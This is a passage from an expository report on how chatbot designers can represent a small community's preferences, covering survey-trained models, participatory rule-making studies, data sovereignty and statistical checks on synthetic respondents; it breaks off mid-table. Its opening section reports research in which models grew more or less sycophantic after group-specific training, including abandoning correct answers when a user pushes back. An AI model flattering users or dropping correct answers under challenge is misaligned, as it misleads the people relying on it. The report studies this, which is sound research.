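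DPO training improved the model's match with every group's most common answers on new questions, but by unequal amounts. The average match rose from about 40% to 53% for Democrats and from 35% to 42% for Republicans, roughly doubling the gap between them. The match for women rose about three times as much as the match for men. The researchers caution that unequal gains aren't necessarily unfair, since some groups' answers may start further from the model's own.

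They then measured sycophancy, the tendency to please a user rather than be accurate or candid, on questions unrelated to the training. In one test, the models replied to people whom a Reddit forum had judged to be at fault in a personal dispute. In others, a user stated a false belief or challenged a correct answer with "Are you sure?" None of the tests mentioned the group a model had been trained on.

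The effect of the training on these replies varied by group. Models trained on Republicans' answers became less affirming towards the people in the disputes in all four cases, while those trained on Democrats' became more affirming in three of the four. The Democrat-trained models also abandoned fewer correct answers when challenged. Within almost every group, some measures of sycophancy rose while others fell, so averaging them into a single score hid at least half of the change.

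One of the disputes concerned a man who left work for five hours while his 92-year-old grandmother was in hospital. A Democrat-trained model generated a response excusing him and blaming the employer, while the Republican-trained version generated one defending workplace rules. Zhao and colleagues point out that this may be a moral view carried over from the survey answers rather than flattery. They trained each version only once, and differences between groups were clearly larger than chance on only three of the seven measures. Still, a designer who trains a model on C's views about family should check its answers about employers, money and being wrong after training.

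### The fifth of C who prefer X

Suppose the designer avoids all these mistakes, learns that exactly 20% of C prefers Reply X, and trains a separate version of the chatbot for C on the full percentages. With the same training settings as before, that version gives Reply X only 0.4% of the time.

If the chatbot has a million users, 50,000 belong to C. Under the original model, which nearly always gave X, 40,000 of them usually got a reply they would have rejected. Now the other 10,000 do. That is a large improvement, but those 10,000 were getting the advice they wanted until the designer classified them as members of C. They may include the people with the most reason to want advice for themselves alone, such as someone whose family is the problem. Their complaints will also be harder to notice, because the company has recorded the chatbot as fixed for C.

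Giving X a fifth of the time, to match the group's opinion, would be worse than always giving Y. Members would get X or Y at random, so only 68% would get the reply they prefer, instead of about 80%.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge a similar loss in their own method, writing that a model offered as a group's voice "carries its plurality and not its range". They also dropped respondents who leaned towards neither party, and their gender question offered only "male" and "female". A designer who builds one version for "men in C" and another for "women in C" likewise leaves out anyone who is neither.

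### Every average simplifies

A defender of stand-ins could answer that all statistics leave things out. Nobody thinks a census wrongs a town by reporting its average age. Leaving C out also portrays it, since a chatbot that always advises only the individual presents individual decision-making as normal and C's way of deciding as nonexistent.

A designer can't avoid portraying a community by declining to estimate its views, because omission also affects how the community is portrayed. In *AI's Regimes of Representation*, Qadri, Shelby and colleagues (2023) showed AI-generated images to 36 people with knowledge of Pakistan, India or Bangladesh. Participants objected to stereotypes, to the use of dominant subgroups as the default, and to a model's failure to depict something from their culture at all. They did not demand perfect accuracy, and recognised that a subject like "a South Asian family"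 has many legitimate versions.

Human stand-ins are not always better than language models. In *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), people made larger errors when predicting the judgments of the other gender than those of their own, while a language model's errors stayed fairly stable across genders. But the test measured how well they predicted ratings, and a model could do that well while giving a poor account of people's reasons.

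The comparison with a census is less convincing. A report that "20% prefer X" shows that members of C disagree. A synthetic member who explains why "we" consult our elders doesn't show this, and neither does a model that answers Y 99.6% of the time. So the designer can accept the need to simplify and still prefer percentages with a margin of error, or another form that keeps the disagreement visible, to an invented spokesperson. A simulated voice is also harder for C to challenge than a number. *Justice After Identity* (2026) calls synthetic representation without voice or accountability "technocratic ventriloquism".

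Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026), in *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, try to make this measurable. They propose that researchers report how errors are distributed across subgroups, how they built the synthetic sample, and how much of the real disagreement within each subgroup it preserves. They count both too much and too little variation as failures. They also want researchers to choose the subgroups before seeing any results and to report results for the worst-served subgroup alongside the average. But they warn that 30 human respondents can't support a strong claim about a subgroup either way. If the designer has 20 raters from C, four of whom prefer X, nobody can tell whether a synthetic sample fairly portrays people in C who prefer X.

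Their advice on choosing subgroups is useful even without a synthetic sample. In an example about electric car charging, they suggest separating households with a private charging point from those without one, because that determines whether a household can respond to a cheaper night rate. Income or age would be a rougher guide. For family advice, the equivalent might be to group people by whether they live with relatives or depend on them for money.

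### When to ask the person instead

Membership in C is a poor guide to who wants Reply Y. Of all the chatbot's users, 30.5% prefer Y, made up of 14% who are in A, 12.5% in B and 4% in C, so about seven in eight of the people who want Y are outside C. If the chatbot gave Y to everyone in C and X to everyone else, 72.5% of users would get the reply they prefer, compared with 69.5% if everyone got X. The chatbot could instead ask, "Would you like to involve your family in this, or think it through on your own first?" Asking would do better if it led to the reply the user prefers more than 72.5% of the time.

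Research on individuals supports the same conclusion. Chen and colleagues found that none of their four models predicted a person's answers better than a simple table of what people with the same demographics usually say. On the international survey, the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table. Telling a chatbot the user's group can also make it treat people differently without serving them better. When Zhao and colleagues did this in a one-line instruction, the model's match with the group's most common answers rose by only about one point on average, but its sycophancy changed by roughly as much as it did with DPO training.

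Asking adds a step, some users will ignore the question, and its wording can influence them. But a question about family is less intrusive than one about religion or ethnicity, and it also works for the member of A who lives with three generations of relatives. When the chatbot can't ask, it can give both kinds of advice in one reply.

Identity should still be considered when a user brings it up or when the answer depends on it, as with a question about C's marriage rules. Audits also require it. Some decisions affect the group as a whole. If someone in A asks the chatbot what people in C are like, the chatbot can't arrive at a fair answer by questioning that user. Wang and colleagues consider simulation most troubling for questions of this kind, where an answer's meaning depends on the experience of being a member, and less troubling for routine labelling. To describe C, the designer needs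 accounts from several of its members, including some who disagree with the rest.

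## Collecting a community's own judgments

The designer must first find members of C who are willing to give accounts, then decide what to ask, whether to collect ratings, interviews or group discussions, what to pay, and who may use the answers. An outsider's assumptions can still shape any of these steps, even if everyone who answers belongs to C.

### Finding people to ask

Most designers don't know anyone in C, so they start with an organisation that does. For *RelAItionship Building* (2025), Kim, Balloli and colleagues examined how 37 AI projects recruited participants and interviewed five researchers experienced in such projects. The projects most often recruited through organisations, and all five interviewees relied heavily on personal networks. Writing to strangers had mixed results. One interviewee described a colleague who emailed dozens of local nonprofits but started no collaborations.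 Another thought an unexpected offer of payment could look like "weird marketing research", and advised explaining what the group knows that others don't.

Whoever recruits the raters also influences their answers. Suppose C's largest religious association supplies 50 raters, and two of them prefer X. The designer would conclude that C is almost unanimous. If a students' club then supplies 50 more, and 20 of them prefer X, the combined figure is 22%. That is close to the true 20% only by luck, but the gap between the association's 4% and the club's 40% shows how much the recruitment route matters. Recording the route beside each answer makes this comparison possible. At least one route should bypass organisations, because people who have fallen out with their families may have left the association too.

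One interviewee had left out a group because the necessary approvals could have added years to the project. The interviewee regretted this and thought that even a small, biased sample would have been better than none. That is probably right for discovering objections, though not for estimating percentages. Kim and colleagues interviewed only researchers they already knew of, so their findings are better evidence of what researchers find difficult than of what communities want.

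### Letting members name what matters

If a community's members can only vote between two replies, they can't say that both miss the point. They need a chance to say what matters before anyone writes the replies.

Outsiders are often wrong about what will bother people. *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?* (Moats and Ganguly, 2024) describes an informal focus group in which teachers in Kolkata used ChatGPT to write quizzes. The researchers expected complaints about culturally foreign examples, such as a grammar question about a quick brown fox. The teachers didn't mind the fox example, but one worried that if ChatGPT wrote similar quizzes across the country, students would learn to predict the questions.

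*CALMA* (Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) introduces a procedure that starts without a list of qualities to rate. Participants first learn what the model is for and practise describing replies, using examples from an unrelated subject so that the practice doesn't suggest answers. They then chat freely with the model about subjects relevant to its purpose. Afterwards, they label its replies with the values they see in them and sort the labels into broader groups. Finally, they meet to agree on which qualities matter most.

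The researchers tried this on a history tutor with students at MIT and professionals from India. The MIT students asked about subjects such as the assassination of Malcolm X, and the Indian group about colonial rule and Kashmir. When the MIT participants all labelled the same reply about Thanksgiving, their labels included "factual", "dry", "racially biased" and "American viewpoint". The Indian group was mostly concerned with religious and colonial bias, and the MIT group with race and cultural framing. Because both groups used the word "bias", a questionnaire with a box marked "biased" would have hidden this difference.

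Discussion made the labels more precise. One participant thought that if an American student asks about the first president, the answer should just be George Washington, but that an answer about who invented printing should also cover inventions outside the West. A developer could turn that distinction into an instruction much more easily than they could a request for "less Western bias".

The procedure is demanding for participants. Until the researchers improved the training, early participants produced labels such as "summary" and "introduction", which describe a reply's structure rather than its values. Neither group was a representative sample, and the pilot did not include training a model. Soni and colleagues warn that group discussions can reproduce existing power relations, and suggest smaller sessions for people who might otherwise go unheard. In C, those people might include young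 women who live with their parents.

### What discussion adds

*STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), a four-stage study by researchers at Google DeepMind, used a more structured procedure in which the researchers chose the conversations and participants judged them. The study recruited 44 people in the United States: 12 women, 9 Latino participants, 11 African Americans and 12 Southeast Asians.

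1. Outside experts listed themes in harmful speech about each group. A language model then generated hundreds of conversations on each theme, with one chatbot trying to provoke another. The researchers selected between six and ten for each session, favouring ambiguous cases over obviously offensive ones.
2. Participants privately rated how appropriate the chatbot's replies were on a seven-point scale and gave their reasons. They then discussed the conversations in a 90-minute video session with others from their group, and rated them again. Each community had two sessions. The first included a question about which themes were missing, and the researchers used the answers to choose conversations for the second.
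3. Two researchers turned the comments into rules. When a participant said a reply "came off as judgmental and mean", they wrote a rule against being rude or judgemental towards the user.
4. Four experts checked whether the rules were clear and faithful to what participants had said.

This produced 38 rules. The researchers sorted them by type and did the same with published rules for Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama 2, and Sparrow, an earlier DeepMind chatbot. The table shows the percentage of each set that falls under each main type. Some rules are counted under more than one type.

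| What the rule asks for | STELA | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 10.6% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Impartiality | 21.3% | 0% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Helpfulness | 19.1% | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% |
| Humility | 12.8% | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Factual accuracy | 10.6% | 2.4% | 8.3% | 6.7% |
| Honesty, including about being an AI | 10.6% | 15.9% | 20.8% | 0% |
| Respect for human rights | 0% | 11.0% | 0% | 13.3% |

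Although the conversations were about harmful speech, the participants' rules put more emphasis on fairness between groups, evidence for claims, and not making assumptions about the user. But the percentages are shares of rules, not of participants. A rule went into the set even if only one of the two researchers had noted it, so one participant's remark could count as much as something everyone said. Human rights may be missing from the rules only because none of the conversations prompted anyone to mention them.

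The participants' reasons are more useful than the counts, because a low rating alone doesn't explain a participant's concern. In one conversation, a user from rural Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship, and the chatbot rules it out because the user has worked as a software engineer for five years and so is "no longer considered underprivileged". A Southeast Asian participant wanted the chatbot to admit that it couldn't tell and refer the user to someone who could. Another worried that a hasty answer about money might put someone off higher education altogether.

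Bergman and colleagues acknowledge that participants neither wrote the rules nor tried to reach a consensus, and that nobody yet knows whether a model trained on community rules would do less harm. Discussions this small can explain why C's members choose as they do, but the 20% figure must come from ratings by many members. Interviews suit subjects that people won't discuss in front of their neighbours. For example, a woman might say only in private that she wants advice without her family's involvement.

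### Rules that a community writes for itself

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a research organisation, gave communities more control over the wording. CIP's *Community Models* describes software that lets members propose principles for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals through Polis, an online polling tool. The software sorts voters into opinion groups by how they voted and keeps the principles that have high support in every group. When a user asks a question, the model drafts an answer, checks it against the principles and revises it, so nobody has to retrain the model.

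CIP collected judgments from Sri Lankan journalists, Nigerian digital influencers, and the Second Life Project, a community of people rebuilding their lives after long prison sentences. Members of the Second Life Project wanted the chatbot to recommend talking to a lawyer before contacting a parole officer. They knew two things that few outsiders would have thought of: ordinary advice can put former prisoners at risk, and a therapist employed by a parole department may pass on what a client says.

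All three communities finished their rules and got a working chatbot, but CIP reports that their members hardly used it. It gives no figures. CIP says this is because people can already get what they want from a personal chatbot by asking for it. It now recommends collective rules mainly for systems that individuals can't control, such as a school district's AI tutor or a hospital's triage software. Members also easily agreed on ideals like respect but found it much harder to say what those meant in practice, so CIP suggests starting with questions that existing chatbots get wrong.

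If CIP is right, C's members would do better to spend their time on the welfare office's system for deciding which families to visit than on a special chatbot for family advice.

### A thousand Americans and almost nobody from C

CIP's earlier project with Anthropic, described in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), recruited a national sample of 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. Participants proposed 1,127 statements about how an AI should behave and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant statements, 275 remained. They selected the statements with the broadest support until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, and reworded them as instructions for choosing between two replies.

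About half of the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on the needs of disabled people. The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models scored nearly the same in general knowledge and mathematics. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, with a particularly large improvement for disability. It was two to three points worse at reflecting the opinions of every American political group, probably because it more often declined to give opinions.

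These results show that public input can change a model without making it less capable, but not that the participants got the model they wanted. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the model followed its principles, and the people who compared the two models in conversation were paid raters from a data-labelling company.

This process could easily miss a community as small as C. A community of 500,000 adults makes up about 0.2% of American adults. A random sample of 1,002 people would contain about two of its members on average, and one such sample in seven would contain none. The researchers would have needed about 52,000 participants to expect 100 from that community, so recruiting 100 of its members directly would be far cheaper. The researchers also couldn't balance the sample by race, because the survey company didn't offer it as a category. They excluded people unfamiliar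 with generative AI because their pilots had produced poor data, and they recommend more preparation for communities where few people have used the technology.

Even 50 members of C might not have affected the result. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the shares of each opinion group that agreed with it, and the pass mark was in effect about 0.72. A hypothetical statement might say that the AI should encourage people to make personal decisions alone. In this example, the software finds two opinion groups, one of 600 people and one of 400, and all 50 members of C are in the smaller one.

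| Voters | Number | Share agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| Larger opinion group | 600 | 90% |
| Smaller opinion group, except C | 350 | 95% |
| C | 50 | 20% |

About 86% of the smaller group as a whole agrees, so the score is 0.90 × 0.86, or 0.77, and the statement passes. If the software had treated C as a separate group, the score would have been 0.17. CIP presents this method as a safeguard against the tyranny of the majority, but it protects only groups that are large and distinctive enough for the software to find. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, and C's case gives some support to that description.

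A separate sample from C would solve the counting problem but leave open how much say C should have when its members disagree with the rest of the country.

### Answers that people haven't settled on

Some of the answers will not be firm opinions. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where the same person had scored very similar material more than once. In PRISM, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of 683 such pairs. One rater scored a chatbot's routine greeting in reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. In a second dataset, of harm ratings, someone scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

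Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish between people who have no opinion but answer because the form requires it and people who form an opinion on the spot from whatever comes to mind. They examined 44 cases in which a PRISM rater gave identical exchanges scores that differed by at least 15 points. They judged that 25 reflected no real preference and 14 reflected a preference formed on the spot.

Random answers pull an estimate towards 50%. If 30% of C's raters had no view and chose between X and Y by chance, the designer would record 29% support for X instead of 20%. The designer could detect this by asking everyone again a week later. Half of those guessing, or 15% of all raters, would change their answer. If everyone else answered the same way twice, the designer could work out that 30% were guessing and recover the views of the rest:

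(29 − 0.30 × 50) / 0.70 = 20%.

Real people don't fit this pattern exactly, but repeating a few comparisons takes little effort and gives a rough idea of how large the problem is. Offering "no preference" and "it depends" as answers also helps.

A change of mind can be informative. For example, a member of C might choose X, hear in a discussion that the user depends on her parents' income, and switch to Y. The first answer was sincere, and the second adds a condition that the chatbot could ask about. But people also switch because a respected elder is in the room. Taking private ratings before and after the discussion, as Bergman and colleagues did, and asking for reasons each time helps to distinguish these two kinds of change.

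Discarding inconsistent raters is riskier. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent people from the harm dataset, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts, because the remaining people tended to see more harm. It is not yet known whether that would produce a better model. In a sample of 50 people from C, the same filter might remove those who had never used a chatbot, who may be typical of C. Consistency checks also miss raters who always use "helpful" in a different sense from everyone else. The group discussions in CALMA are better suited to finding such differences.

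### Whom to ask next

C's members will not have time to judge every pair of replies. A designer might let a language model predict all their choices and collect real answers for only a fifth of the comparisons. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to choose that fifth. The method prioritizes a comparison if the model's prediction is probably wrong, if the designer has given extra weight to the person making the comparison, or if the model's other predictions represent that person badly.

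Nobody knows in advance which predictions are wrong, so the method compares them with those of three other models. If the main model gives a probability p that someone prefers X, and the other models' average is m, the expected error is

m(1 − p)² + (1 − m)p².

Suppose p is 90%. If the others average 30%, the expected error is 0.57, and the designer should probably ask the person. If the others also say 90%, the expected error is only 0.09, and the designer will probably spend the money on another question. But all four models may be wrong about C in the same way. If the true probability is 20%, the real expected error is 0.65, but the method still calculates 0.09 and will skip the question that most needed asking. The designer can guard against this by reserving part of the budget for C beforehand and choosing some of its questions at random.

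Giving one group extra weight disadvantages others. In tests with simulated people, Ding and colleagues doubled the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of them. That tenth received over a third of the questions, and the accuracy score for its data rose by 9 to 10 points, but the average score for everyone fell. Giving more priority to whoever was worst represented at the time reduced both the loss to others and the chosen group's gain.

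Training narrowed these differences. With real answers for 20% of comparisons, the method recovered 75% to 86% of the average benefit of having all of them. But in the two collections where the researchers compared four ways of setting priorities, the trained models' scores varied by at most 0.13 points, so better data about C may make little difference to what C's members get from the chatbot. The "real" answers in these training tests were synthetic. Thirteen people ranked some of the finished replies, but they judged whether the replies suited an invented person, and nobody has yet shown that the method serves an actual community.

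The designer also has to decide how many people to recruit. Twenty members judging 50 pairs each would produce 1,000 answers, as would 200 members judging five each. Either way, each pair gets 20 answers on average. But with only 20 raters, one unusual household could affect the results for all 50 pairs. Recruiting more people is worth the extra cost as long as the designer can still afford to explain the task properly.

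### Pay, results and permission

Bergman and colleagues paid each of their 44 participants $150, at $75 an hour, for a total of $6,600. The full cost was higher because they also needed a recruiter, a moderator and experts. Kim and colleagues' interviewees say that a partner organisation's staff also need to be paid for coordinating.

Paying communities for their judgments doesn't answer the objection that companies extract their knowledge without giving them any power. In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to design ways for the public to influence its models. Moats and Ganguly point out that OpenAI didn't commit to following the results, and cite Marci Harris of the civic technology group POPVOX, who described exercises with nothing at stake as "market research".

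A community gains more from something it can keep or enforce. One of the ten teams, Ubuntu-AI, worked with African artists on an image generator that would trace each picture back to the artists whose work it drew on, so they could be credited or paid. C's members might ask for a copy of the data, a written commitment about what the company will do if most of them prefer Y, and a date by which it must report back in their own language. Somebody also has to maintain what the project produces. Three of the five researchers Kim and colleagues interviewed said the systems they had built for nonprofits were no longer in use.

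The designer and C's members should agree on permissions before anyone rates a reply. The agreement should cover which models the company may train, whether it may pass the data to others, whether it may use the answers to build synthetic members of C, and what happens when someone withdraws. If a model has already learned from a person's ratings, deleting them from a file won't remove their influence unless the company also retrains the model.

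These questions will soon affect many more communities. In September 2026, a coalition of 60 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation, set a five-year goal of making AI usable for an estimated 3.4 billion people who speak poorly served languages (Gates Foundation, *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people*, 2026). In its statement, published by the Gates Foundation as *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, the coalition promises shared language data, benchmarks and tools, and protection for privacy, consent and data sovereignty. The statement doesn't mention asking speakers which replies they prefer. The benchmarks could include such judgments, but the members have yet to work out the details.

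Pollard (2026) reports in *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* that existing work by the coalition's members includes a Google-funded project to record more than 150,000 hours of speech across every district in India. Recordings like these could help a chatbot understand every word a member of C says, but it might still give Reply X.

### When a community declines

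Individual consent does not fully protect small groups, because if 100 members of C agree to share their answers, a company can use those answers to model everyone else in C. The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, address this by giving rights over data to peoples as well as to individuals. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control (which includes the authority to refuse), responsibility and ethics.

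In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, asked speakers of te reo Māori, the Māori language, to record themselves reading aloud, and collected about 300 hours of speech in ten days. It used the recordings to build its own speech recognition software and declined to give them to outside companies. It wrote a licence, based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, that requires others to get permission and to use the data for the benefit of Māori. A community could apply the same terms to its judgments of chatbot replies, although the recordings themselves are not preference data.

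The coalition may find this difficult, because its statement commits it both to making data open to every builder and to respecting data sovereignty. A community that wants Te Hiku's kind of control can't release its data under a licence that lets anyone use them. Pollard describes one possible compromise, the Mozilla Data Collective, a platform where communities can share data on their own terms.

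People decline for different reasons, and the designer should ask about them once, without pressing. One of Kim and colleagues' interviewees thought a refusal can reflect distrust of the institution, since a researcher is always "working in the wake" of whatever their university has done to that community. Others may find the pay too low or the subject too private. Moats and Ganguly add that people who discuss a technology freely may conclude they don't need it.

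If a community refuses to take part, a designer who treats the refusal as missing data will fill the gap with a synthetic respondent. The community's members would then be modeled as if they had agreed, but without pay or any say in the terms. Treating the refusal as a decision means recording who made it, what they refused and why, and not modeling the community by other means.

It also matters who refused. The religious association can decline to supply raters, but it can't forbid a student in C to take part. C's elected council has a better claim than the association does to decide on a model of the whole community, though some members may still disagree with the council.

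The chatbot will keep answering C's members after the refusal. The designer can respect the refusal and still improve those answers, because the chatbot needs no data about C to ask users whether they want to involve their families. If the company later offers better terms, such as a binding vote or control over the data, it has good reason to ask C again.

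## Testing a stand-in, and what to do when none is good enough

Until members of the community give feedback, a designer can test a stand-in only on other groups that have already given theirs. Once a few dozen members have responded, the designer can measure how much the stand-in's preferences differ from theirs, and may no longer need the stand-in.

### Hiding groups whose answers are known

In the held-out group test, the designer treats a well-surveyed group as though it were C, hides its answers, predicts them with the stand-in and measures the error. The stand-in could do well on a single group by luck, so the designer repeats the test on several.

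1. Choose the groups, the questions and the largest acceptable error before seeing any results.
2. Remove all of one group's answers, including any that helped to write or adjust the prompts.
3. Predict them with the stand-in and with simple rivals, such as the average of everyone else.
4. Record the errors, put the group back and hide the next one.

The most useful groups to hide are small, poorly documented or linguistically distinct, like C. It also helps to hide their closest neighbours. Kim's hidden segments were easier cases than C because people of the same age stayed in the sample.

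Simple statistical methods are hard to beat. When Chen and colleagues predicted individual Americans' survey answers, an ordinary regression on demographic traits was right 62% of the time, while the best language model was right 59% of the time. The models also exaggerated the gaps between groups two- to fourfold. On the international survey, in up to 41% of cases, a model showed a gap of at least 25 points where the real gap was 10 points or less.

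A designer who wants to know how C differs from A should therefore test the gap as well as each group's figure. A stand-in that is 15 points too high for both groups still gets the gap right. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) compared two ways of using a model on survey questions from four European countries. Having DeepSeek answer as individual people gave a better estimate of the gap between older and younger people, but asking it directly for each group's answers gave better group averages.

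Some methods do well on groups left out of their training data. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) describes a way to fine-tune a model on survey answers. In five surveys, its estimates were closer to the truth than the training data for 94% to 99% of respondent types, compared with 6% to 12% for plain prompting. It stayed accurate for types missing from the training data, perhaps because similar people were present. It also beat other methods in countries it had not trained on, which is closer to C's case.

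### The worst group, the spread and the margin of error

Suppose a stand-in misses five hidden groups by 3, 4, 5, 6 and 32 points. The average error of 10 points might be tolerable, but if only the last group speaks a minority language, as C does, 32 is a better guide to the likely error for C. Kutzner and colleagues point out that the largest groups dominate an overall accuracy figure and errors in opposite directions cancel out. They want researchers to keep groups with no real respondents in the results and mark them as untested.

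The designer should also check whether the stand-in reproduces the disagreement within each group. When a question allows only two answers, the average determines the spread, so this test needs ratings on a longer scale. The variance of the stand-in's ratings divided by the variance of the real ones should be close to 1. Two samples of real people won't match exactly either, and the difference between them shows how much deviation to allow.

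*Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi, 2026), which used a European survey of attitudes to AI, found that averages, spread and individual accuracy need separate tests. Of the four language models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted individuals best, but others sometimes came closer to the real spread. Statistical models trained on the real answers predicted individuals even better, but their predictions varied far too little. Several language models preserved much of the real ordering of age and education groups. The researchers are cautiously favourable towards synthetic samples and recommend testing whichever property the intended use depends on. Choosing a default reply for C mainly requires an accurate average, while training a model on synthetic comparisons also requires a realistic spread.

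The stated margin of error needs its own test. If 65% of 1,000 synthetic members of C prefer X, the usual formula gives a margin of three points, although the true figure is 20%. Generating more answers narrows the margin without bringing the estimate closer to the truth.

Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, choose the number of synthetic answers by testing different numbers on similar questions with known human results. For each number, they calculate a 95% interval for every question and count how often the interval misses the human result. They then take the largest number for which at most 2.5% of the intervals miss, provided every smaller number also passes. The limit is half the usual 5% because the human results come from samples and contain errors too.

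The chosen number also indicates roughly how many real people's answers would be as informative as the model's. If it were four, the interval for C would run from 18% to 100%, even before the method widens it further. Such an interval would reflect the uncertainty accurately but be nearly useless. The guarantee holds on average across similar questions, so the designer still has to assume that C's question resembles the test questions.

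Members of C should review any stand-in that passes these tests, because it can produce a good percentage but give reasons that nobody in C would give. Reviewers should write down their own estimate before seeing the stand-in's figure, so that it doesn't sway them. They can then read its answers, mark anything false or insulting, and say who in C it leaves out.

Asking whether the answers sound authentic is a weaker test. According to *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026), a model's answers can still contain systematic errors when people can't tell them from human ones. A few reviewers can find a serious fault, but they can't confirm a percentage or approve anything on C's behalf.

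### Why passing elsewhere doesn't certify C

If the stand-in passes on all ten hidden groups, that result is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 26%, even if the groups were a random sample of all communities. C also isn't a random choice, since communities that supply few raters tend to have little writing for a model to learn from.

High overall accuracy doesn't solve this problem, because a model could be right about 95% of users and wrong about every member of C. Hullman and colleagues explain that even small errors can seriously distort a comparison if they vary by group. They cite a simulation in which a model's labels were 90% correct, but an estimate based on them was off by about 30%, and its 95% intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

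A model may also have learned the known groups' survey results in training, and researchers seldom rule this out. Of 53 reviewed studies comparing models with people, only one tested the models on new scenarios. Performance can also depend on the topic. Hullman and colleagues cite research in which models reproduced 77% of published experimental effects, but only 42% for socially sensitive topics such as race and gender.

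### Diagnostics for synthetic panels

A synthetic panel can be wrong because it contains the wrong mix of people or because, even with the right mix, it answers incorrectly for them. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, September 2026) proposes three diagnostics to tell these faults apart.

| Diagnostic | What the designer calculates | Proceed | Abandon the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
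| Overlap | Effective sample size after weighting the panel to match the real population | Above 10% of the panel | Below 1% |
| Agreement between models | Correlation between different models' rankings of the subgroups | Above 0.80 | Below 0.50 |
| Calibration | How closely real answers rise and fall with synthetic ones in each subgroup | Slope of 0.5 to 1.5 | Slope with the wrong sign |

A designer can use the first two tests to reject a panel without collecting human answers, but not to justify trusting one. Tigre and Souto require evidence from real people for that, and they limit any approval to the kind of question, model version, prompt, population and time that were tested.

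They applied the diagnostics to American election data, in which people had rated the Democratic Party from 0 to 100. The ratings by Falcon-40B, an older model, were 18.7 points too low for Democrats, 3.7 too low for independents and 3.0 too high for Republicans. No single adjustment could fix all three. Adding 18.7 points to every rating would correct the Democrats' figure but leave the Republicans' 21.7 points too high.

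Three models agreed on the order of the party groups in these data, even though their averages for Democrats ranged from 55 to 90 and the real average was 73. With only three groups, a matching order is weak evidence anyway.

A more recent panel, made up of digital twins of 2,058 Americans generated with GPT-4.1-mini, did better. The twins' overall purchase rate for groceries was 43.1%, compared with 44.1% for the real people, and calibration slopes by age, race and income were between 0.80 and 0.93. But when Tigre and Souto made high earners the target population, the slopes fell to between 0.21 and 0.28. The twins' correlation with their human counterparts was also much lower on a test of a common reasoning error (about 0.39) than on purchases (about 0.86).

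The cut-offs are rules of thumb that Tigre and Souto haven't validated. They also contradict themselves about a slope that is outside the range but has the right sign, recommending in one place that the panel be abandoned and in another that it be corrected. The slope also doesn't show constant errors. A panel that was 40 points too high for everyone could still have a perfect slope of 1, so the designer should check the plain difference too.

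### Correcting a panel with 50 real answers

Rectification uses a small own sample to correct a large synthetic one. The designer adds to the synthetic average the average gap between real and synthetic answers for the people who replied:

corrected estimate = synthetic average for all of C + (real average − synthetic average among those who replied).

Suppose 65% of a large synthetic panel for C prefers X. The designer recruits 50 real members and creates a synthetic counterpart of each. Of the real members, 22% prefer X, compared with 64% of their counterparts. The corrected estimate is 65 + (22 − 64), or 23%.

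That is a huge improvement on 65%, but nearly all of it comes from the 50 real answers, which gave 22% without any help. The correction also adds noise. The real answers alone have a standard error of about six points. If real and synthetic answers are unrelated person by person, the variances of both add up, and the corrected estimate has a standard error of about nine points:

√((0.22 × 0.78 + 0.64 × 0.36) / 50) ≈ 0.09.

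The panel has made the estimate worse. Better matching between individuals would help, but not enough. Even if the synthetic counterpart of every real X supporter also chose X, the other synthetic X supporters would still stand for real people who didn't, and the standard error would be seven points.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced the modern form of this correction, reports a similar case. In an analysis of deforestation that used a poor predictor, the method needed 40 real data points to reach a conclusion that 35 could support without the predictor.

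A tuned version multiplies the synthetic answers by a number between 0 and 1, chosen according to how well they track the real ones. For C, this could reduce the standard error from 5.9 points to about 5.4 at best. If the two sets of answers are unrelated, the ideal multiplier is zero, but the designer has to estimate the multiplier from the same 50 people.

*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that the tuned version does slightly worse than the real answers alone when the stand-in's predictions correlate too weakly with them. With 50 real answers and bell-curve data, the correlation must exceed about 0.14 for any gain, or 0.21 if the designer chooses the multiplier on one half of the sample and calculates the estimate on the other. Splitting the sample reduces precision somewhat but makes the margins of error more reliable. With 20 answers and a good predictor, the unsplit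 version's 95% intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time.

*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) also reported small gains. The researchers used two American panel surveys and three questions, about daily calorie intake, living standards and the Supreme Court. They had four language models generate answers in four ways, then corrected the averages with 100 real answers.

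| Method | Average error, as a share of the true value | Change in effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic answers alone | 35% to 86% | Not reported |
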